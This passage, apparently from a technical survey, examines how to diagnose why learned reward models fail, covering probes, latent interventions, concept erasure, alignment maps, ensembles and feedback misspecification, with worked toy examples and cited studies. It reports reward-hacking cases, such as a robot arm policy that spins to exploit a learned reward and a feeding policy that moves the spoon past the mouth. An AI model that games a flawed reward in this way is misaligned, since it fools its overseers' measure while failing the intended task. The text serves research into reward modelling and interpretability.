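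The size of the edit matters even for a linear head. Take the grasping robot whose encoder represents covering as $\pm 2$ and holding as $\pm 1$, with head weights $(2, 1)$ and a reward whenever the score is above zero. A hovering hand has the latent $(2, -1)$ and scores 3. Swapping in the second number from a real grasp raises the score to 5, and erasing the second number raises it to 4. The score responds to holding, but the hand gets the reward both times. A large enough dose can remove the reward, but it has to push the second number to $-4$ or lower, and the encoder never produces anything below $-1$. Swapping in the first number from a hand that isn't covering the object lowers the score to $-5$, which removes the reward.

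Engineers should change the concept in the latents by amounts that occur in real scenes, then compare how much the reward changes with how much it should change. The size of the change matters because a reward head can put some weight on a concept, but too little to make a meaningful difference to the reward.

A response is even less informative when the reward is a distance to a goal latent $g$. Adding a dose $\alpha$ along $u$ changes the squared distance by $2\alpha\, u \cdot (z - g) + \alpha^2$, so the reward generally responds to every direction. The relevant quantity is the concept's share of the distance, as in the earlier example of the ball and the bright background.

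### What each outcome suggests

Combining a probe with an intervention gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reward responds | Reward does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept decodable** | The reward uses the concept, but perhaps too weakly or in the wrong direction, which would be a readout or fitting gap | A readout gap or a fitting gap |
| **Concept not decodable** | The probe missed the concept, or the edit changed something else as well | Perhaps a representation gap, or a probe that missed the concept and a head that ignores it |

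The top right cell follows from the definitions. If a probe recovers the concept accurately on deployment scenes, the representation gap is small, so most of the reward's error must come from the readout class or the fit. A probe of the same form as the head helps show which. If it succeeds, the head could have used the concept, and the problem is the fit. If only a more flexible probe succeeds, the head may be too simple.

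The bottom right cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unchanged reward doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the latents. Suppose one robot's latents encode only covering, while another's encode both covering and holding, but its reward head gives holding a weight of zero. Opening the fingers behind a covering hand changes neither robot's reward, yet only the first has a representation gap. Editing the latents doesn't help if the probe hasn't found a direction for the concept, because erasure and dosing both need one.

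*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases that a probe alone would have misdiagnosed. In its experiments, a simulated finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The networks forecast motion instead of computing rewards, but the test is the same. The researchers measured how strongly the forecast depends on a property and divided this by how strongly the true outcome depends on it. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the property as strongly as the true outcome does, and 0 means it doesn't depend on the property at all.

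In one model, a linear probe explained only 12% of the variance in drag during contact between finger and object, partly because drag hardly shows during contact. The probe did much better on glides, but still much worse than a network trained on the raw observations. Even so, the model's forecasts of how far a released object would glide shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04. Another model was trained with extra targets that made the properties easier to read. A probe read drag almost perfectly on its glides, but the forecast distance grew with drag instead of shrinking.

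Tan and colleagues then froze that second model and trained new heads to predict the effect of a push. One objective was to predict the whole future latent, and the other was to predict only the difference the push would make to the object's position. The second objective cut the error from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect. Both used the same latents, so the improvement came from how the researchers fitted the head. Supplying the true physical properties barely helped the heads trained on the first objective, which is further evidence that missing information wasn't the main problem.

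### Attribution and swapping in two reward models

A large language model used as a reward model often has a linear head, so it is tempting to read the reward's workings straight from the weights. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether this works on two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Both have 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Every block adds its output to a running sum, and the head scores the final sum:

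$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the input embedding, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $\ell$. Each block's term is its attribution, meaning its direct contribution along the reward direction. To measure a block's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and reran the rest of the network.

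Nadaf studied about 695 preference pairs per model, and the last MLP block was almost always among the ten largest contributors. But attribution did not predict the effect of swapping. The rank correlation between the two across the 64 blocks averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, because swapping every block takes about half an hour per pair. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, so the averages are imprecise. Still, none of the six is close to the strong positive correlation needed to use attribution in place of swapping.

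On one Skywork pair, the last MLP block had the largest attribution, 5.60, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that redundant parallel paths compensate if one late block fails, but nothing can make up for damage to an early block. That can't fully explain the result for the last block, since no later block can compensate for it. A block that contributes equally to both answers would also have a large attribution and a small swapping effect. Early blocks influence the reward mostly through later blocks, and attribution leaves out this indirect influence.

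The reward change of 30.31 is also suspicious. Rewards for preferred and rejected answers in that category differed by only 6.4 on average, so swapping one block moved the reward far more than replacing the whole answer usually does. Mixing two answers may have put the network in a state that no real answer produces.

Nadaf also added varying amounts of six concept vectors, such as formality and helpfulness, and found that Skywork's reward rose linearly with the amount added. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the network represents the concepts as linear directions, but it may reflect the head's linearity and reveal little about the concepts. For all six, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept and reward directions, as the formula $\alpha\,(w \cdot u)$ predicts for vectors of equal length added close to the head.

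### When removing a decodable direction changes nothing

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a language model uses the information a probe finds. It erased the directions the probe relied on, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and compared that change with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, applied this kind of test to a small network that solves Sudoku by repeatedly revising two internal states. Linear probes on one state detected violations of the row, column and box rules with about 88% accuracy. Removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones. Removing that whole state at every step lowered cell accuracy by 19.3 percentage points. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each latent as a sum of a few features from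 a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why a network may use the rules it encodes even if its behaviour doesn't change when we erase what a probe reads. Suppose the latents store a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can recover the fact perfectly. If the network uses the second copy, its behaviour stays the same even though it depends completely on the fact. If it uses the first copy instead, its performance collapses even though the latents still contain the fact.

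Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one network, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the erasure and 0.988 when the probe was refitted afterward. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, erases its direction and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Erasing all of these directions reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3%. The representations had seemed irrelevant only because the first test erased too little.

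Rodrigues and Kang's result could have the same cause, since they removed only the directions their probes had found. An easy control is to fit a new probe after the erasure. If that probe still succeeds, unchanged behaviour does not support any conclusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) follows this rule with a language model's representation of truth. At one layer, truth was still decodable at 0.91 to 1.00 after the erasure, and the researchers called their result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

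Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a subtler dissociation in a language model instructed to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They split a truth probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the features best aligned with the probe also strongly influenced the model's answer. Removing these features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a side effect of general damage. The experiment shows that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to whether it affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignores the concept, because the probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour.

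*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that random directions vary so much in their effects that comparing against a single one can make a relevant concept look irrelevant. Random directions can also change the outcome at high doses. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two doses where steering worked most clearly, though its effect still differed from that of the probe's direction by at least 17 points in each test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) added another useful control by also erasing a direction that had failed its validation tests. If that had changed the model's behaviour, it would have meant that the erasure was causing general disruption.

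### Latents that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show how a swap can produce a latent outside the natural range. Suppose all natural latents lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. They also found such shifts in practice with three common intervention methods.

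Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore the direction of the shift. Others activate a pathway that real inputs never use, and the reward may then respond to the edited concept as the engineers expected, but through that pathway. A purely linear head has no such pathways, so the problem arises with nonlinear heads and with edits in earlier layers.

Nobody knows in advance which pathways a real network leaves unused, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own to four language models. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. For each successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch these units off and check whether the intervention still worked.

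Measuring how far the edited latent lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On a task about pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural latent identified false successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because they tended to lie closer to natural latents than real successes did. Liu and Chen's test limits each later unit to the values it takes on natural inputs that lead to the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It reached 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of units was unusual. A refinement helped in only some of these cases.

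In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test where researchers searched for effective directions other than the genuine one. So the problem may be rare in ordinary use, but it becomes more likely when researchers search for an edit that works.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a training term that keeps edited latents near natural ones. For a robot, engineers can check more directly with paired scenes, by comparing the edited latent and its reward with the latent and reward from a photograph in which the fingers are actually open.

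### Erasing a concept together with its neighbours

A good edit should change the concept's encoding as intended, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls completeness, and leave everything else unchanged. These aims conflict when the concept is correlated with others.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change to the latents that removes all their covariance with a concept whose labels are known. If the label for holding, $D$, is $\pm 1$ and both values are equally common, the formula replaces each latent number $z$ with $z - \mathrm{Cov}(z, D)\,D$. In the original training clips, covering and holding always agree and the latents are $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$. Their covariances with $D$ are 2 and 1, so every latent becomes $(0, 0)$. A head that used only covering would lose its whole signal, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that it had depended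 on holding.

In deployment, where holding and covering agree 60% of the time, the first covariance falls to 0.4. Erasing holding then changes the covering number by 0.4, which still changes the output of a head that ignores holding. The formula leaves covering unchanged only when the two are uncorrelated. The control is therefore to fit the erasure on a balanced set of scenes, where half of the hands covering the object are grasping it and half are hovering.

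Kumar and colleagues show that repeatedly erasing a concept can also remove the main task's own features. The more the concept correlates with the task, the more of these features are lost, until the classifier can only guess. Measuring success by how much information about the concept remains makes this worse. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes a toy vocabulary in which a word's stem largely reveals whether it is singular or plural. Even after grammatical number is perfectly erased, the stem still carries information about it, and removing that information would mean deleting the stem.

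*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers a partial solution by erasing a concept while keeping the latents' covariance with the task label. Engineers could use it to erase covering while preserving holding, provided the two sometimes differ, but not to erase holding, which is this robot's task label.

These methods remove only linear information about the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept afterwards. If the reward head has hidden layers, the probe used to check the erasure should have them too.

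### Alignment maps that can find any algorithm

Distributed alignment search finds the concept's direction by training on swaps between inputs, instead of using the probe described so far. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might implement, such as "detect holding, then reward it". They then train an alignment map, which is an invertible function that converts the latents into new coordinates. The map is trained so that swapping one coordinate between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. High accuracy on these swaps counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

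But a flexible map can compute the algorithm's result itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The main assumption is that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input. The map can then recover the input from the latent, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a latent that leads to the required output.

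The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that training will find one that works on new inputs. But in the paper's experiments, training did find such maps, even for networks that could not do the task. On sentences where one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. Linear maps came close to 100% only after the model had been trained. These results make an untrained copy of the network an essential control, and they suggest keeping the map linear.

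*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linearity isn't a complete safeguard. Suppose the latents record covering and holding as $\pm 1$ and the head gives them weights $(1, 0)$, so it ignores holding. A hovering hand has the latent $(1, -1)$ and a real grasp has $(1, 1)$. Replacing the hovering hand's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the grasp's gives $(2, 0)$, which raises the score from 1 to 2. The reward appears to respond to holding because the swap turned a difference in holding into a change in covering. A general linear map can amplify this effect until the decision flips.

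The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. In one experiment, a linear map made a language model's choice between singular and plural verbs depend on whether the subject was male or female, a rule that no competent speaker of English follows. In another, the researchers found a plausible "carry the one" feature in a model that adds two-digit numbers. Swapping the feature changed the answers as predicted, but removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them, but not proof, because other parts of the network could have compensated, as the researchers acknowledge.

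They also plotted the model's output across those two dimensions. When a feature is genuine, natural latents already lie in the regions that produce their own outputs, but with the parasites, one axis separated the inputs and a perpendicular axis controlled the output.

The simplest protection for a reward is to fit the concept's direction to labels of the concept and never to the reward's response. The engineers should then repeat the test with real scenes. When the hovering hand closes its fingers around the mug, the scene's latent changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, but the score stays at 1.

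## Does more data repair the reward, or only a changed representation?

Besides using probes and interventions to examine a reward as it stands, engineers can try to repair it and see how the error changes. If training on correctly labelled scenes fixes the reward while the encoder stays frozen, the latents already contained the concept. If the error levels off well above zero no matter how many scenes the engineers add or which head they use, the latents probably lack it. If changing the encoder fixes the reward, the cause is harder to identify, because a new representation can make up for poor data as well as for missing information.

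### Crossing the data with the model

For the grasping robot, the engineers can film more clips of the same kind, in which covering and holding always agree. Or they can film separating clips, which include hovering hands and grasps seen from the side. They can keep the linear head, replace it with a flexible one, or switch to a new encoder that stores holding in a latent of its own. The toy world of holding and covering gives the deployment error for each combination:

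| Data and model | Latents $C$ (representation gap) | Latents $(C, D)$ (fitting gap) | Latents $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$ (readout and fitting gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of clips, linear head | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Separating clips, linear head | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Separating clips, flexible head | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Separating clips, new encoder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More clips of the same kind never help here, because each encoder maps them to the same two latents as before. Separating clips are enough to close a pure fitting gap, but with the latents $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$ they work only together with a flexible head. A flexible head alone also fails, because the old clips don't train it to score hovering differently. An engineer who tried the two repairs one at a time would see both fail and might wrongly blame the encoder.

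The table leaves out the case of a new encoder trained with the old clips, where the result depends on how the encoder scales $C$ and $D$. The widest-margin linear head followed covering when the encoder represented $C$ as $\pm 2$ and $D$ as $\pm 1$. If the encoder represents $C$ as $\pm 1$ and $D$ as $\pm 2$, the same procedure gives $D$ twice the weight of $C$ and the error is zero. Both encoders store the same information, so changing the encoder can repair a fitting gap without new labels.

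### The error floor under a frozen encoder

A more informative test is to keep the encoder frozen and refit the head on increasingly large sets of separating clips. Suppose the deployment error is 0.30 with 1,000 clips, 0.20 with 4,000 and 0.15 with 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the distance to 0.10, so the error is approaching a floor near 0.10. Errors of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 with the same numbers of clips would be approaching zero.

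No head can get its error below $E_Z$, so a representation gap always produces an error floor. Randomly wrong labels on 10% of the test clips would produce the same floor, and so could a head that is too simple or a camera that never showed the space between hand and object. The engineers should therefore check that several kinds of flexible head stop at the same error, and that a network trained on the raw images from the same clips reaches a lower one. If the heads stop at 0.10 and the network reaches 0.02, the encoder seems to be responsible for about 0.08 of the error. If the network also stops at 0.10, a new encoder is unlikely to help.

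The linear map that repaired CLIP's score on familiar pairs was a success of this kind, since CLIP's own weights never changed.

### Why retraining the whole network hides the answer

Unfreezing everything and training on the new clips would be simpler, but it might not tell the engineers which robot they had started with. If the images show the hovering hand's shadow, this training could bring all three robots to zero error.

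Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how well retraining can hide a poor representation. They trained 278 copies of a small language model on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each copy had to learn its own map. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then retrained all the weights on a new task, which was to find the angle between two lines that join cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two.

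The median copy scored 0.89 on new questions of the trained kind. Scores on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although all the copies had nearly the same loss at the end of pretraining. The copies that generalised worst tended to have changed their weights most. Yang and Park then repeated the retraining with a penalty on changes to the latents. With the penalty, accuracy on the trained kind of question ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and correlated more strongly with the mixed scores (0.67, up from 0.51). Without it, copies with poor maps had fitted the task by changing their latents.

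The penalty slowed these changes without preventing them, and a complete freeze made even the good copies generalise worse. A frozen-encoder test can therefore underrate latents that need only a slight adjustment.

Retraining can also fail when the right data are available. Some copies of the network had seen no statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world. Adding such statements after pretraining left the score on mixed questions at 0.11, even though every weight was free to change, and none of 25 runs passed the researchers' threshold for generalisation. In a separate experiment, Yang and Park fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, which raised the score from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities left the score at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry.

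Strictly, this isn't a missing concept, although it looks like one because changing the representation worked when adding data did not. As long as a latent identifies its city, it determines the city's coordinates. A large enough lookup table over the old latents would therefore give every answer, but the networks never found such a function.

### Three robot tasks from 2022

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study comparing more data with changed inputs. The researchers trained reward networks for simulated robots on pairs of attempts, using each task's true reward to label the better one. Each network received a hand-written list of features, such as joint angles and distances, which stands in for frozen latents. In the main experiment, the list included everything the true reward depends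 on. The researchers then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With the most data, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training attempts, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in them. The learned reward gave this policy an average of 45.0 and the properly trained policy 3.4, so the spinning policy was doing what the learned reward encouraged.

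Tien and colleagues then removed features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, and performance improved drastically. Deleting inputs can't close a representation gap, because it adds no information. It can't close a readout gap either, because the original network could have ignored those inputs by giving them zero weight. The improvement must therefore come from a better fit, so most of Reacher's failure looks like a fitting gap.

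A larger network did not reliably help. In one comparison it came slightly closer to the true reward on the training attempts (0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent) but further from it on the states the policy visited (0.707 against 0.598). This is what the crossed experiment predicts for a richer readout without separating data.

Feeding is also a fitting gap, but more data partly repaired it. The robot has to bring food to a person's mouth, and in almost all the training attempts it approached from the front. The learned reward favoured a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which kept falling as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. The training attempts included random actions, so a larger set probably contained more of the rare moments when signed distance differed from actual distance.

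A different feeding experiment comes closest to a true representation gap. When the researchers hid the features that describe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The remaining features don't reliably determine whether food has reached the mouth, so no amount of preference data would make the reward right. A policy trained on the true reward without the food features succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the reward needed those features but the policy didn't.

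The hidden-food reward was also wrong on its own training distribution, at a distance of 0.684 from the true reward compared with 0.165 when the food was visible. Most of the other bad rewards looked fine on their training distributions and failed only once a policy moved away from them. A large distance on the training distribution is therefore a useful warning sign, but only if the training attempts include some that spill the food as well as some that feed successfully. A representation gap may not explain the whole drop in success, because a reward for keeping the spoon level might have produced good feeding without any information about the food.

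In the itch-scratching task, the robot has to touch the right spot, move the point of contact by more than a set distance and keep the force below a limit. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant features all failed to produce a policy that scratched the itch. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratching motion. According to Tien and colleagues, the reward network already had all the information needed to compute this input.

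If so, the new input added no information and the representation gap was already zero. The failure seems more likely to be a fitting gap than a readout gap, because a network with two hidden layers should be able to combine a few thresholds, and larger networks did no better. In that case, training settled on simple trends that hold throughout an attempt and never found the combination. One could settle this with a probe, training a network of the same size to predict "scratched" from the original features, using labels for it. If the network succeeded, the readout class would be rich enough.

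One exploratory test fits the predictions badly. The researchers repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, labelled them and continued training the reward. These attempts should have exposed exactly where the reward was wrong, yet the policy was still poor after 50 rounds. There may have been too few new attempts, or each update may have opened a new loophole. If separating data fails to repair the reward, that is therefore only weak evidence of a missing concept until the engineers have tried enough of it on a freshly fitted head.

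### Separating data and refitted heads since then

Later work has mostly tried to supply the separating data. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with misleading correlates. In several of them, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stands still. Successful agents stop at the goal, so the learned reward can favour calm water. (The video game CoinRun has a similar problem, since the coin is always to the right during training.) The paper's method picks the attempts whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward and asks a person to rank them.

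With the same number of questions, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty one. It hardly changed in a task about finding the right door. The inputs did not change, so the gains came from fitting the reward better. The evidence is modest, with five runs per task. The method also derives many extra comparisons from the ranking, so the choice of attempts may not explain all of the improvement. Two other methods that choose their questions did no better than ordinary preference learning on most tasks.

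Asking people for reasons is another way to separate a concept from its correlates. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding a stated reason to each comparison significantly reduced reliance on irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the latents of language reward models into factors that should affect the reward and factors that shouldn't, such as answer length.

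In image classification, combining separating data with a frozen encoder is called last-layer retraining. Researchers refit only the final layer of a trained network, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, in this case on a small dataset in which the misleading correlate is balanced. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns the right features well enough but weights them badly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-affected group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This is to be expected when someone must know about a correlate to balance it. For example, refitting on clips that balance covering would not correct for the colour of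 the tablecloth.

### Ensembles that share an encoder

Another way to change the representation is to pretrain the same network again with a different random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) did this with T5, a family of language models. The study pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. But when two of them were used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time if their pretraining seeds differed. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to score each other's picks too highly.

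Averaging several reward models helped more when they came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task with the largest models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. So the encoder affects how a reward behaves beyond its training data. However, the researchers fine-tuned whole networks, and different seeds may arrange the same information differently, so these results don't establish a representation gap.

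The members of each ensemble still shared errors. Training on one ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and training on another doubled the length of summaries. The preference data may have led every member to the same shortcut, or every member may have lacked the same concept. Agreement among reward models can't show which of these happened, or that the reward is right.

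Ensembles on a single frozen encoder reveal even less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten linear heads on one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. If that model gave a good answer and a bad one the same latent, all ten heads would settle on the same in-between score, so they would agree and still be wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) fine-tuned whole networks, but they all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this ensemble brought no benefit, and that its designers suspected the shared starting point was the cause.

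### Supplying velocities to world models

A still image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so velocity is a natural candidate for a missing concept. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested for it on simple simulated tasks in three kinds of world model: DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn with the task's reward, and LeWM, which learns only to predict. Nonlinear probes on the frozen latents recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, relative to a control trained on shuffled labels, whose error is set at 100%. Velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and were clearly higher for models that learned from images than for models that received the true state.

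In CartPole, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The researchers then added the missing quantity, the true velocities of the cart and pole, to the image encoder's input and retrained each model from scratch. The last column of the table compares the predicted latents with the latents of the images that followed, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Model and input | Velocity error, without → with true velocities | Ten-step prediction ($R^2$), without → with |
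|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 131% → 1.8% | 0.28 → 0.80 |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 11.5% → 1.9% | 0.30 → 0.81 |
| LeWM, one frame | 130% → 1.3% | 0.79 → 0.99 |
| LeWM, three frames | 10.2% → 1.3% | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| DreamerV3 | 9.5% → 8.1% | 0.64 → 0.38 |

Latents from a single frame contain no usable velocity information, because one image doesn't show motion. Latents from three frames contain most of it. For TD-MPC2 and LeWM, adding the true velocities nearly eliminated the remaining velocity error and improved the predictions. DreamerV3's velocity error barely changed, so we can't tell from its result how better velocities would have affected its predictions.

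Yet control barely improved. TD-MPC2's task score changed little and DreamerV3's fell. LeWM's score with three frames rose from 151 to 178, while a version that received the true state scored 757. LeWM's planning objective depended on the cart's position and the pole's angle but not on velocity, so velocities could help only by improving the predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider add that swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which they measured the improvement. The latents did lack velocities, but that wasn't the main reason for the poor control.

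Another experiment kept the information constant and only made it harder to use. The researchers passed the true state of CartPole through up to three layers of lossless scrambling, then trained the models on the result. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. The input determined the state in every case, so LeWM failed because it hadn't learned a good representation of the state. Comparing only the scrambled and unscrambled versions could wrongly suggest that the scrambled input lacked the state.

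### When every available objective makes the person look irrational

With some robots, engineers can't access latents, only a set of objectives that the robot can represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use human behaviour to look for missing features. If a person seems to act almost at random under every available objective, the person may care about something the robot can't represent.

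Let $x$ be the path along which a person guides the robot's arm, $\Phi(x)$ its features, such as total distance from the table, and $\theta$ the weights that turn features into a cost. The probability of the demonstration is

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar x} e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(\bar x)}}$$

where the sum runs over 1,500 alternative paths. The number $\beta$ is the person's apparent rationality. At $\beta = 0$ all paths are equally likely, and at high values the person nearly always takes the cheapest one. The weights have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would change nothing. The robot updates its beliefs about $\theta$ and $\beta$ together, and raises a flag if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$.

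The test covers every available objective, so a badly chosen $\theta$ can't trigger the flag. Low values across all of them point to a representation gap, a readout gap, or noisy feedback.

Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct objective a high $\beta$. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, a distance the robot had no feature for, the probability spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of $\beta$. The test therefore worked in both cases.

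The method failed when a known feature could explain behavior caused by the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. Training clips in which covering and holding always agree create the same problem, and both cases were remedied with data that separated the two features. Here, adding demonstrations from other people who avoided only their bodies lowered the robot's confidence.

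Noisy feedback can produce exactly the same number as a missing feature. Suppose a robot can reward only covering, and a person who cares about holding judges deployment scenes. The judgments agree with covering 60% of the time. If a right and a wrong answer differ in cost by one unit, the best-fitting $\beta$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}} = 0.6, \qquad \beta = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

If the robot has the correct feature but learns from a careless judge who is wrong 40% of the time, the result is again 0.41. Showing the judge the same scenes twice would help tell the two cases apart, since random mistakes vary between showings and a consistent preference doesn't. It wouldn't catch mistakes that people make consistently. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured going straight down. A single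 demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together pointed to the right objective.

The researchers also built a faster version for people who push the arm while it is moving. It estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes sideways to straighten a cup and the arm happens to drop a little, the push took more effort than lowering the arm required, so $\hat\beta$ is small. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that learned less from such pushes ended up closer to the intended behaviour when the feature was missing ($p = 0.001$). It still had not learned what the participants wanted, though it had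 avoided learning something false. When the feature was present, it did no worse.

### When the person lacks the concept

Feedback can also mislead when the person's picture of the situation is too simple. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this with mazes that contain a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks stand in the way, but a walker can pass through notches in some of them. A simulated walker who prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches can reach pink in only one of three mazes, and goes to yellow in the other two.

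A standard method assumes that the walker knows the whole maze. It concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred yellow. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward $R$ together with $\tilde T$, the walker's own idea of which moves are possible:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

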